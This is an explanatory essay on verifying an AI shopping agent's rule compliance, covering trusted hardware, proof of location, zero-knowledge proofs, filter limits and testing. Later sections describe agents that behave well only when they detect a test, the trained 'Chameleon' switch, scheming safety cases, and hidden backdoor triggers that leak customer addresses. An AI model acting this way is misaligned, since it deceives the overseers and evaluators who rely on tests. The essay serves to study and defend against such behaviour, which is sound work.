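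Some attacks don't require opening the case. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors using only software. The attacker has to control the host's software and be able to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, and the machine's owner can do both.

The attack defeats AMD's safeguard against exposed attestation keys. A Milan chip derives a separate attestation key for each firmware version by hashing the root secret repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer versions. Old firmware can't compute a newer key, because that would require reversing the hash. If a flaw exposes one version's key, AMD can release an update, and verifiers can require the new version. But someone with the root secret can compute the key for every version, so even a report of fully updated firmware may be false.

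Shen and Qin reported the second part of the attack to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on a previously disclosed vulnerability. The shop's simplest response would be to reject attestations from Milan processors, the only generation on which Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack.

### Hosting with an independent cloud

The shop could require the software company to run the spending check in somebody else's data centre, where the software company's employees can't open the server. Rezabek and colleagues treat the cloud provider as a disinterested third party, reasoning that it would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering with its own machines.

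That argument is persuasive for an order of pans, because Google has nothing to gain from helping a small software company evade a 500-euro limit. The argument is less persuasive if the cloud provider also operates the agent or has invested heavily in the company that does, and some of the largest AI developers run their own clouds. A single technician could also accept a bribe that the provider would refuse.

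The host also controls the software around the TEE. *TDXRay* (2026) describes an attack on Intel TDX that runs entirely in software on the host. A malicious or compromised cloud operator could use it without touching the hardware, so physical security does not prevent this type of attack. In November 2025, the researchers notified Intel and six companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private AI services: Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

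Jin and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves for their guardrail proofs. Amazon both hosts the machine and signs the attestation, so the shop has fewer companies to trust. But if Amazon made a false statement, the shop would have no second company's signature to check it against.

### Proof of location

The software company could promise to use an independent cloud and then run the agent in its office, since an ordinary attestation doesn't include the machine's location. Several schemes address this with an identifier that is unique to each processor and appears in the attestation or its certificates:

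- Google has a public registry of the machines in its cloud. Flashbots, which develops software for Ethereum, explains that a verifier can take the identifier from a TDX attestation and look it up with a single request.
- Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a machine's owner sign a certificate for its identifier. They work only with Intel's TEEs.
- AMD can provide a registered cloud company with its own attestation keys, so that the signature shows which cloud the machine belongs to. Sakurai notes that AMD intends this for cloud providers, not for organisations in general.
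- Sakurai's TEE Anchor has the owner sign the identifier too, but works with Intel, AMD and Arm. It added about 5 milliseconds to each verification in tests on Intel's TEEs. Sakurai works for Acompany, which released the tool.
- Rezabek and colleagues add evidence from a TPM, a security component that records which software a machine started with. The cloud provider certifies the TPM, and the protocol ties its report to the TEE's attestation. If somebody breaks that tie, the verifier still has an ordinary attestation.

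These schemes can help even after a key theft. Suppose the software company extracts the key from its office server. Intel's certificate ties that key to the server's identifier, which isn't in Google's registry, so the shop would reject the document. A key that somebody extracted before the machine reached the data centre is more dangerous, because that machine's identifier would be in the registry. Sakurai therefore suggests resetting the relevant platform data when a machine is installed, and withdrawing its certificate when the owner sells it.

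A signed identifier is only the owner's statement that it keeps the machine somewhere safe. TEE Anchor lets any organisation issue such certificates, including the software company, which the shop doesn't trust. A certificate from that company would be strong evidence that the server belongs to it, but the shop would still have to take its word that the server is kept safe. The certificate helps only if it comes from a host that the shop has chosen or would have chosen.

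The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group separate from the paper of the same name, spreads this decision over several organisations. Its registry links processors to physical locations. zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance, says that several members check and sign each entry and that no member can change one alone. *Proof of Cloud*, by iExec, another member, compares an entry to a car's identification number. Sakurai lists the evidence that can support an entry, including visits by members and tamper-evident radio tags, and considers the process more costly than his own.

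A visit shows where a machine was on that day, so the shop also has to rely on the tags or repeat visits to show that nobody has moved it. It has to trust the members to apply their own standards, too. If they accepted a machine in somebody's garage because they trusted its owner, the entry would still have all the right signatures. A verifier should find out what evidence an entry requires and whether the members who approve a machine also earn money from it.

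### Combining hardware from different makers

The shop could also demand two attestations for every order, one from an Intel machine and one from an AMD machine. The purchasing agent would run once, and both machines would apply the spending check to its order. A forger would need keys from both machines, which protects the shop if one maker has a flawed design or a dishonest employee.

Using chips from two makers adds little if both machines are in the software company's office, because physical attacks have worked against both makers' chips. Placing the machines with two different hosts would be much better, since the company would then need to corrupt both hosts.

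Phala's *Attestation Integration* describes a system that works with Intel TDX on Google Cloud and with Amazon's Nitro. If a verifier accepts either kind of attestation for the same order, instead of requiring both, an attacker can choose the weaker one, so the choice reduces security.

The two documents also have to refer to the same order or machine. Chuang and colleagues could use another computer's NVIDIA attestation because the software accepted the processor's and GPU's documents without checking that they came from the same computer. Apple's two-vendor protection in Google's data centres depends on the same kind of link between documents.

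### The assumptions behind a zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof avoids these problems because it doesn't matter who owns the computer that produced it. But proving a model's computation takes far longer than running it in a TEE. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites TEE systems that took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as unprotected ones to run two image-recognition models.

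The verifier trusts mathematics that nobody has proved to be secure. In Gopalakrishna's spending proofs, the commitment to an amount is $C = vG + rH$. It is binding only if nobody knows the number $x$ for which $H = xG$. Someone who knew $x$ could commit to 800 euros, or 80,000 cents, and later open the same commitment as 48,000 cents by replacing $r$ with

$$r' = r + \frac{32{,}000}{x}$$

because

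$$48{,}000\,G + r'H = 80{,}000\,G + rH$$

The shop would have a valid proof that the order was below 500 euros. Finding $x$ from $G$ and $H$ requires solving the discrete logarithm problem, which today's computers can't do. Designers also have to choose $H$ so that nobody can know $x$ from the start, usually by deriving $H$ from the hash of a public phrase. If the software company supplied $G$ and $H$ without explanation, it might have chosen $x$ first.

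Some proof systems need a setup that uses secret random numbers, which must then be destroyed because anyone who keeps them can forge proofs. Groth16, a popular system with very short proofs, needs a new setup for every new set of equations. Developers usually ask many people to contribute randomness in turn, and the result is secure if at least one of them deletes their contribution. A supplier could contribute and delete its own randomness, and then wouldn't have to trust the others. Systems based only on hash functions need no secret setup, though their proofs are usually longer.

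The shop also has to trust whoever turned the rule into equations. The owner might have meant the 500-euro limit to include delivery, while the equations check only the price of the goods. An order for 480 euros of pans with 60 euros of delivery would then get a valid proof. Few shop owners can read such equations, so most would depend on a reviewer, as they would for the code inside a TEE.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that a proven statement can mean something very different from what customers think. A provider declares a large model but fills much of it with zeros and other specially structured weights, so that answering a request only requires the computation of a much smaller model inside it. The proof is valid because the provider committed to those weights, but the customer doesn't get the abilities of a large model. Comparing commitments or attaching a test score could expose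 this, as it could when a provider sells any cheaper model under the name of a more expensive one.

The provider may sometimes be unable to prove a response for numerical reasons. *FlashProve-Next* points out that this depends on the model's hidden internal values, so each failure reveals a little about them and the system is not strictly zero-knowledge.

### Who approves the code and the policy

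Every method compares something with a version that somebody has approved. Anyone who can change that version can often change the rule without breaking any hardware or cryptography.

| Method | What needs approval | Who decides at first | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator guardrail | The filters and their thresholds | The operator | The operator, at any time |
| Human audit | The scope and the standard | The auditor and the company, or the law | Both of them in a new contract, or lawmakers |
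| Signed log | The policy file and the list of valid keys | The operator, with the log's admission rules | The operator, but a new commitment leaves a dated entry |
| TEE attestation | The accepted measurements and firmware versions | Whoever sets up the verifier's software, with the chip maker | Whoever can update that software or its lists |
| Replay check | The declared model and the pass mark | The operator declares the model and the verifier sets the pass mark | Each for its own part, if the contract allows it |
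| Zero-knowledge proof | The equations, the public limit and the committed weights | The system's designers and whoever signs the limit | Whoever can issue a new verification key or sign a new limit |
| Outside enforcement | The rule and the approver's key | The shop | The shop, and any bank employee who can reset them |

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes using TEEs to check how an AI model scored funding applications, notes that an attestation's strength depends partly on how current the verifier's list of approved measurements is.

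If the shop's software downloads the list from the software company every night, the company controls rule A again, even though the hardware works correctly. The company can write a version of the spending check with a limit of 5,000 euros and add that version's measurement to the list. The next attestation will be genuine, and the shop's software will accept it. The company also controls rule A if it supplies the program that checks the attestation, because it can make that program display "verified" whatever the document contains.

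If the shop instead accepted one measurement and never changed it, the first security update would stop all orders. If it allowed new versions but never removed old ones, the company could go back to a version with a known flaw and still pass.

A workable procedure needs people outside the company. The company might publish the new source code and its measurement in a public log, and two reviewers chosen by the shop might each rebuild the program and sign the measurement if it matches. The shop's software would accept the new version after a week and reject the old one a month later. For an urgent repair, both reviewers could agree to skip the waiting period, and the log would record this. One dishonest reviewer could delay an update but couldn't approve a bad one alone.

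A single kitchenware shop can't afford to maintain its own list. A trade association or an insurer could maintain one for thousands of shops that use the same software, but any mistake in it would then affect all of them.

The shop also relies on the chip maker to decide which firmware versions count as up to date. The TEE.fail attack worked on a machine with that status, so "UpToDate" doesn't mean that nobody has tampered with the server. Intel advises verifiers to understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected.

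### When moving trust helps

All of these methods require some trust. A zero-knowledge proof requires the least, because the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover's computer, but someone still has to supply the right input and write the right statement. The other methods mostly shift trust from the operator to someone else, which can still be very valuable, even when it involves more parties.

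Some invented numbers show why. Say three in ten software companies would break rule A if they could do so unnoticed. With a bare promise, a shop has a 30% chance of picking one of them. Now let the spending check run in an independent cloud, and give the chip maker, the host and the reviewers each a 2% chance of failing in a way that the software company could exploit. The chance that at least one fails is

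$$1 - 0.98^3 \approx 5.9\%$$

If those failures are independent of the software company's honesty, the chance that the shop has picked a dishonest company that can also escape detection is about $0.30 \times 0.059$, or 1.8%.

The calculation changes if the software company hosts the machine itself, because the host's honesty is then no longer independent of the operator's. If every dishonest company were also willing to tamper with its server, the figure would return to 30%. Many wouldn't, so the true value would be between 30% and the figure for an independent host. The shop therefore gains more from parties that have no stake in the order than from one company that fills several of the roles.

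It also helps if the trusted party has a narrow job. The bank only has to compare an amount with a limit and check a signature, and the shop can test both with a 501-euro payment. No shop can test whether Intel protects its root key. But Intel has far more to lose than the software company, and researchers around the world look for flaws in its products, which is how the public learned about TEE.fail.

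Many verifiers rely on the same few chip makers. A flaw in a common processor affects everyone who accepts its attestations, and they may all learn of it on the same day, whereas a failed check at a bank harms that bank's own customers. An operator with only a few small orders at stake could reasonably accept that risk, but a supplier asked to ship 80,000 euros' worth of pans on credit should also ask for the owner's signature.

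## What a valid proof does not establish

Suppose all of these trust assumptions hold. Nobody has stolen a signing key, the reviewers understood the code they approved, and the bank is honest. The shop then has valid proof that the declared model wrote tonight's order of 480 euros and that the published spending check approved it, but the order could still be for 40 garlic presses that nobody will buy.

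### What the owner wanted

Rule A limits the size of a payment, so the agent can comply while paying 12 euros each for garlic presses that cost 7 elsewhere. The owner could add rules about prices and stock levels, but a proof would still cover only the conditions that somebody wrote down.

Following a rule can also cause harm that its author didn't foresee. Say a supplier discovers that the handle of one of its pans comes off when hot, and asks the agent for the addresses of everyone who bought it. Rule B forbids the agent to answer. If nobody at the shop sees the request, the customers keep using the pans, even though the shop has proof that its filter worked. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, argue that a safety assessment therefore has to count what a filter blocks as well as what it lets through. They raise such harm as a possibility and don't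 report finding it in a particular filter.

### One order and a year of orders

A valid proof for one order doesn't show that the agent placed no others, and even a complete set of proofs may not reveal a pattern across orders. Over a year, the agent might place 2,000 of its 3,000 orders with a supplier that charges 8% more than its competitors. Every order is below the limit and looks normal by itself, so somebody has to compare the orders to find the pattern.

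Rule B has the same problem. One email to a supplier includes the detail that a Mrs Keller on Mill Lane was pleased with her knives. Another, a week later, gives her house number, 14. A filter that looks for complete addresses passes both emails, although together they reveal hers. A check with a memory can catch a pattern that its designer anticipated, as the bank's running total does with split payments, but Amer and colleagues exclude attacks that combine several permitted messages from their analysis.

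### The same model with a new input

The shop may know exactly which model it has and still not know how the model will respond to a new message. Otsuka and colleagues make this point about the most mature identity checks for running software, which prove that a trusted process is connected but do not guarantee what it will do next.

The shop could try to find out in advance by having someone analyse the agent's code or test the agent. Both methods have limits that can be stated precisely in mathematics.

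### Rice's theorem

In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that feeds its own code to the predictor and then does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The predictor would be wrong about that program.

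Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever pay more than 500 euros without approval. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether the code contains the word "pay", which anyone can check by searching.

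No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it obeys rule A. For any program Q that makes no payments, we can write a new program: "Run Q. When it stops, pay 800 euros without approval." The new program breaks rule A exactly when Q stops. An algorithm that always judged rule A correctly could therefore also determine whether any such Q stops, which is impossible.

Watching the program run doesn't solve this. If it pays 800 euros, the shop has its answer, but if it hasn't done so after an hour, it still might. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program only a few lines long that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians know of no counterexample below $4 \times 10^{18}$, but nobody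 has proved the conjecture.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that can decide, for every program, whether it is safe. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, and engineers have done this for a whole operating-system kernel.

### A gatekeeper with two rulebooks

Pérez-Acle imagines an AI assistant that writes programs, and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. He asks whether both can be complete, under these assumptions:

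- The programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.
- The rule judges a program only by what an observer can see it do.
- Every verdict comes with finite evidence that a machine can check.

He proves that they can't both be complete for any of the three requirements he studies. In the table, "confirm" means that a single procedure eventually confirms every true case and never confirms a false one.

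| Requirement | Can evidence confirm violations? | Can evidence confirm compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Rule A resembles the first requirement, and Rule B is closer to the confidentiality requirement, which compares two runs that differ only in the secret. If one run publishes "Mill Lane" where the other publishes "Station Road", the leak is obvious. But if one run publishes a line and the second run publishes nothing, the second run may have stopped, which would be a leak, or it may just be slower.

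Any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program also omits some safe ones, and Pérez-Acle shows how to construct such an omitted program. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves the program's own code, and performs a forbidden action if it finds any. The rulebook can't approve this program, because the program would then find the evidence and act on it. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is safe even though the rulebook omits it. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence.

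A time limit makes all three questions answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than running the program in every case. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so a checker that answers early is wrong about that program.

Programs like these are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. About 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe. Watching for 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but watching for 128 steps missed none, whatever the program's length. Pérez-Acle cautions that random programs don't represent what agents write, and he doesn't claim that deployed agents fail or that gatekeeping is hopeless.

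### Filters on a model's output

Amer and colleagues study a filter that examines a model's output before anyone uses it. They call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Assuming the model can produce any finite string of text, they prove that an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning some algorithm can determine for every text whether it is forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

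A program can always determine whether a message contains a banned phrase, but no program can determine in every case whether a statement of arithmetic is false or whether a given program would perform a harmful action. Amer and colleagues prove that it is also undecidable whether a message would lead its recipient to do something harmful, but only for an idealised recipient that carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They write that this is not a theorem about persuasion.

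Real models produce text only up to some maximum length. For any such limit, an exact filter exists in principle, even if it is just an enormous list, but no single algorithm can produce the right filter for every limit. A filter that makes infinitely many mistakes may also make them rarely. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of ordinary use, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted texts as rarely as anyone likes.

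Attackers don't follow ordinary patterns. If an attacker is behind a share $\alpha$ of uses, gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability $\sigma$, and then causes a loss of at least $\lambda$, the average loss per use is at least

$$\alpha \sigma \lambda$$

If one email in 1,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed and each leak causes 10,000 euros of damage, the expected damage is 5 euros per email, however well the filter handles ordinary mail.

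Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule about meaning include a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and attacker it applies to. For rule B, the contract could require the filter to catch 95 of 100 test emails that reveal an address, half of them written by testers trying to evade the filter.

### What these results leave possible

Neither result rules out a check that never approves anything forbidden but rejects some acceptable things. Pérez-Acle recommends a checkable list that includes every program the gatekeeper must allow and none that it must refuse. Programs in neither group may be on the list or left off. Deployed systems already work this way. The eBPF verifier, for example, admits an extension to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove the extension is safe, so it rejects some harmless ones.

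The bank can enforce rule A without predicting what the agent will do. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can enforce a ban on specified actions if and only if it observes every action and can stop each one. The bank meets both conditions as long as the agent has no other way to spend. This is true even if the agent has a tool that runs arbitrary code, because the bank only has to judge the payment.

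For rule B, inspection is enough to show that some programs satisfy the confidentiality requirement. In his simulations, Pérez-Acle counts a program as confidential if it never reads the secret. The shop can get the same assurance by keeping addresses out of the data the agent receives.

If the agent does need the addresses, the shop could restrict its messages to order forms with a product code, a quantity and a date. The agent then couldn't write "the yellow house opposite the station", but it also couldn't ask whether the pans work on an induction hob. It could still in theory encode an address in its choice of quantities, so this check is sound for addresses written as text but not for the full confidentiality requirement.

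Strict lists can reject programs that the rule permits. Pérez-Acle tested some on small models of programs. For the ban on a forbidden action (rule A), the list admitted 72% of the permitted three-state models and 47% of those with five states. For confidentiality (rule B), the figures were 35% and 11%. The lists were deliberately crude, but the results suggest that a shop would give up more useful work for rule B than for rule A.

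Rule B's continuing lack of a formal definition is a bigger obstacle to a better address filter than the theorems are. With a formal definition, an exact filter could exist, because the agent's emails are short.

### Passing a test and behaving well

The software company could instead have an auditor test the agent and attach the score to an attestation. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) analyses what such a score can show. It defines an aligned agent as one that follows the intended rules in every situation. A conditional agent follows them when something suggests a test, and may behave differently otherwise. If every test order comes from "Example Supplies Ltd", the agent could recognise a test by that name.

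His theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions.
- Agents can base their behaviour on clues about whether they are in a test.
- At least two possible agents behave identically in the tested interactions and differently elsewhere.

Therefore, no test limited to those interactions can tell these two agents apart, even if it is repeated, because any given result is as likely from one as from the other.

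Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge, but in deployment they are present only half the time. One agent always tries to avoid the lava. The other takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. In 100,000 test runs each, they failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

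He also built Chameleon, a conditional language model, by training a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model to output a "refuse" label when its system prompt indicated an evaluation and a "comply" label when the prompt indicated deployment. It output the correct label for every new request.

### Objections to the argument

The result depends mostly on the third assumption. If two agents behave identically in every test, it follows almost immediately that tests can't separate them, just as a driving test can't separate two people who drive identically during it. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional, not a universal impossibility, and gives no probability that a real agent is of the conditional kind.

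*Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training tends to produce such agents because it selects for any behaviour that scores well. But an agent that always follows the rule would score just as well, so the scores alone don't favour the conditional one. The paper's remedy fits the two rules in the shop. It recommends removing the forbidden option from the system when a prohibition is clear, and using training and oversight for rules that need interpretation.

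Chameleon is also weak evidence about ordinary models, because Santos-Grueiro trained it to switch, and the switch was fragile. When he reworded the system prompts without changing their meaning, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and neither label in about two thirds. He takes this as further evidence that test results depend on superficial cues. The result also suggests that testers could expose a switch this crude by varying their wording.

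Testers can make their tests look more like real use. Santos-Grueiro derives a bound on how much this helps. Let $I$ be the information that the agent's surroundings reveal about whether it is in a test, and let $V$ be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

If $I$ is 0.005 (in nats, a unit of information), no kind of action can be more than 10 percentage points more likely in use than in tests, which still allows many leaked addresses. Lowering that limit to one email in 1,000 requires an $I$ 10,000 times smaller. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) uses the same approach but doesn't claim that anyone can measure or eliminate this information in practice. The shop can avoid the problem by checking a random sample of the agent's real orders, but it would find a leak only after it happened.

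How much certainty a test must provide depends on the stakes, and a shop that buys pans can accept far weaker evidence than is needed for a system capable of severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument that a model can't secretly work against its developers because it lacks situational awareness. The review points out that tests of behaviour can't distinguish a model that lacks this awareness from one that has it and doesn't act on it. It also notes that systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. At 95% confidence, that would take about three billion tests without a failure.

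An evaluator with access to the model's internals can learn more by using a probe, a tool that reads the model's internal state to detect whether it has switched to unsafe behaviour. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates that if the probe is right 90% of the time in both states, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk in deployment to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. The evaluator also needs samples of real use and must know the probe's accuracy. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to reliable good behaviour and not to another superficial habit.

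### Hidden backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a model, activated by a particular trigger. Suppose an employee of the developer trains a model to add a customer's address to its reply whenever a supplier's quote contains the reference 7731-K. The model behaves normally on all other messages.

A hash identifies a backdoored model as reliably as it identifies a clean one. Attestations, replays and zero-knowledge proofs will also confirm that the declared model is running, because the backdoor is part of that model.

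Tests find a rare trigger only by luck. As with replay checks, testers need about 30,000 random messages for a 95% chance of finding a trigger that appears in one message out of 10,000. An attacker would choose a much rarer trigger. Srivastava proves that some triggers would escape any practical test, assuming that trapdoor one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Someone with the secret can activate the unsafe behaviour at will, while a tester without it has almost no chance of distinguishing the unsafe model from a safe one.

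Access to the weights may not be enough to find a backdoor. Allen and colleagues write that there is no generally effective way to detect backdoors in weights. Checking how the developer trained the model is also difficult. A record of the training data doesn't prove what the data contained, and the result also depends on the training procedure and the computers used. Because most training involves randomness, a verifier can't simply repeat it and compare the weights. Srivastava also cites backdoors that don't need poisoned training examples.

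If researchers find a backdoor in a published version, every shop can still use the hash to check whether its own agent runs that version, much as a batch number identifies recalled food. Limits outside the model, such as the bank's, also keep working no matter what the backdoor makes the agent do.

### Is a transparent AI a trustworthy one?

Allen and colleagues list "Transparent AI=Trustworthy AI" among misconceptions and half-truths, in response to the claim that models become trustworthy if a blockchain records the sources of their training data and the answers they gave. A record that model X received input Y and gave answer Z doesn't prove that X produced Z. Trusted hardware or a cryptographic proof can prove that, but not that X meets its users' expectations or the norms of their industry. A hash of X's weights lets users confirm that they have an authentic copy, but it is even weaker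 evidence that X deserves trust.

This is a good argument against treating proof of execution as sufficient, but such a proof does prevent one common kind of deception, in which an operator advertises a safeguard and doesn't run it. Suppose three in ten operators that advertise an address filter have switched it off, and that the filter catches 54% of violations, the share that Llama Guard 3 caught in one test. A shop that picks one of these operators at random can expect about 38% of violations to be caught. If it accepts only operators that prove the filter runs on every message, the figure rises to 54%, even though the filter itself hasn't improved.

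Proof also makes it worthwhile to compare filters. Without it, an operator could advertise the filter with the best test results and run a cheaper one. Because proof lets customers tell who uses better filters, operators have a reason to pay for them. A dishonest operator may respond by choosing a weak filter and truthfully proving that it runs, so the shop still has to look at the test results.

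### How people may read a proof

That benefit could disappear if customers take any valid proof as a sign that the agent is safe. A shop owner who sees a green "verified" mark beside each order may stop comparing prices or reading the agent's emails. People can misread the padlock in web browsers in the same way. It means the connection is encrypted, and a fraudulent shop can have one too.

There seems to be no published study of how people interpret proofs about AI guardrails, so the size of this risk is unknown. Research on related habits gives some reason for concern. Amer and colleagues cite a survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which people with more confidence in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The survey relied on self-reports and didn't show that the confidence caused the lower effort. Amer and colleagues also cite experiments in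 which interfaces that made people stop and think reduced overreliance, although they were less pleasant to use and helped some people more than others.

Operators have an incentive to encourage the broad reading because "verified safe" sells better than a list of exclusions. Amer and colleagues recommend that an assurance name the policy and the actions it covers, state its assumptions, distinguish proved claims from measured ones, and say who can respond to a challenge. The shop's screen could display such an assurance beside tonight's order: "The published spending check found this payment within the 500-euro limit. It did not check the goods, the price or any other order."
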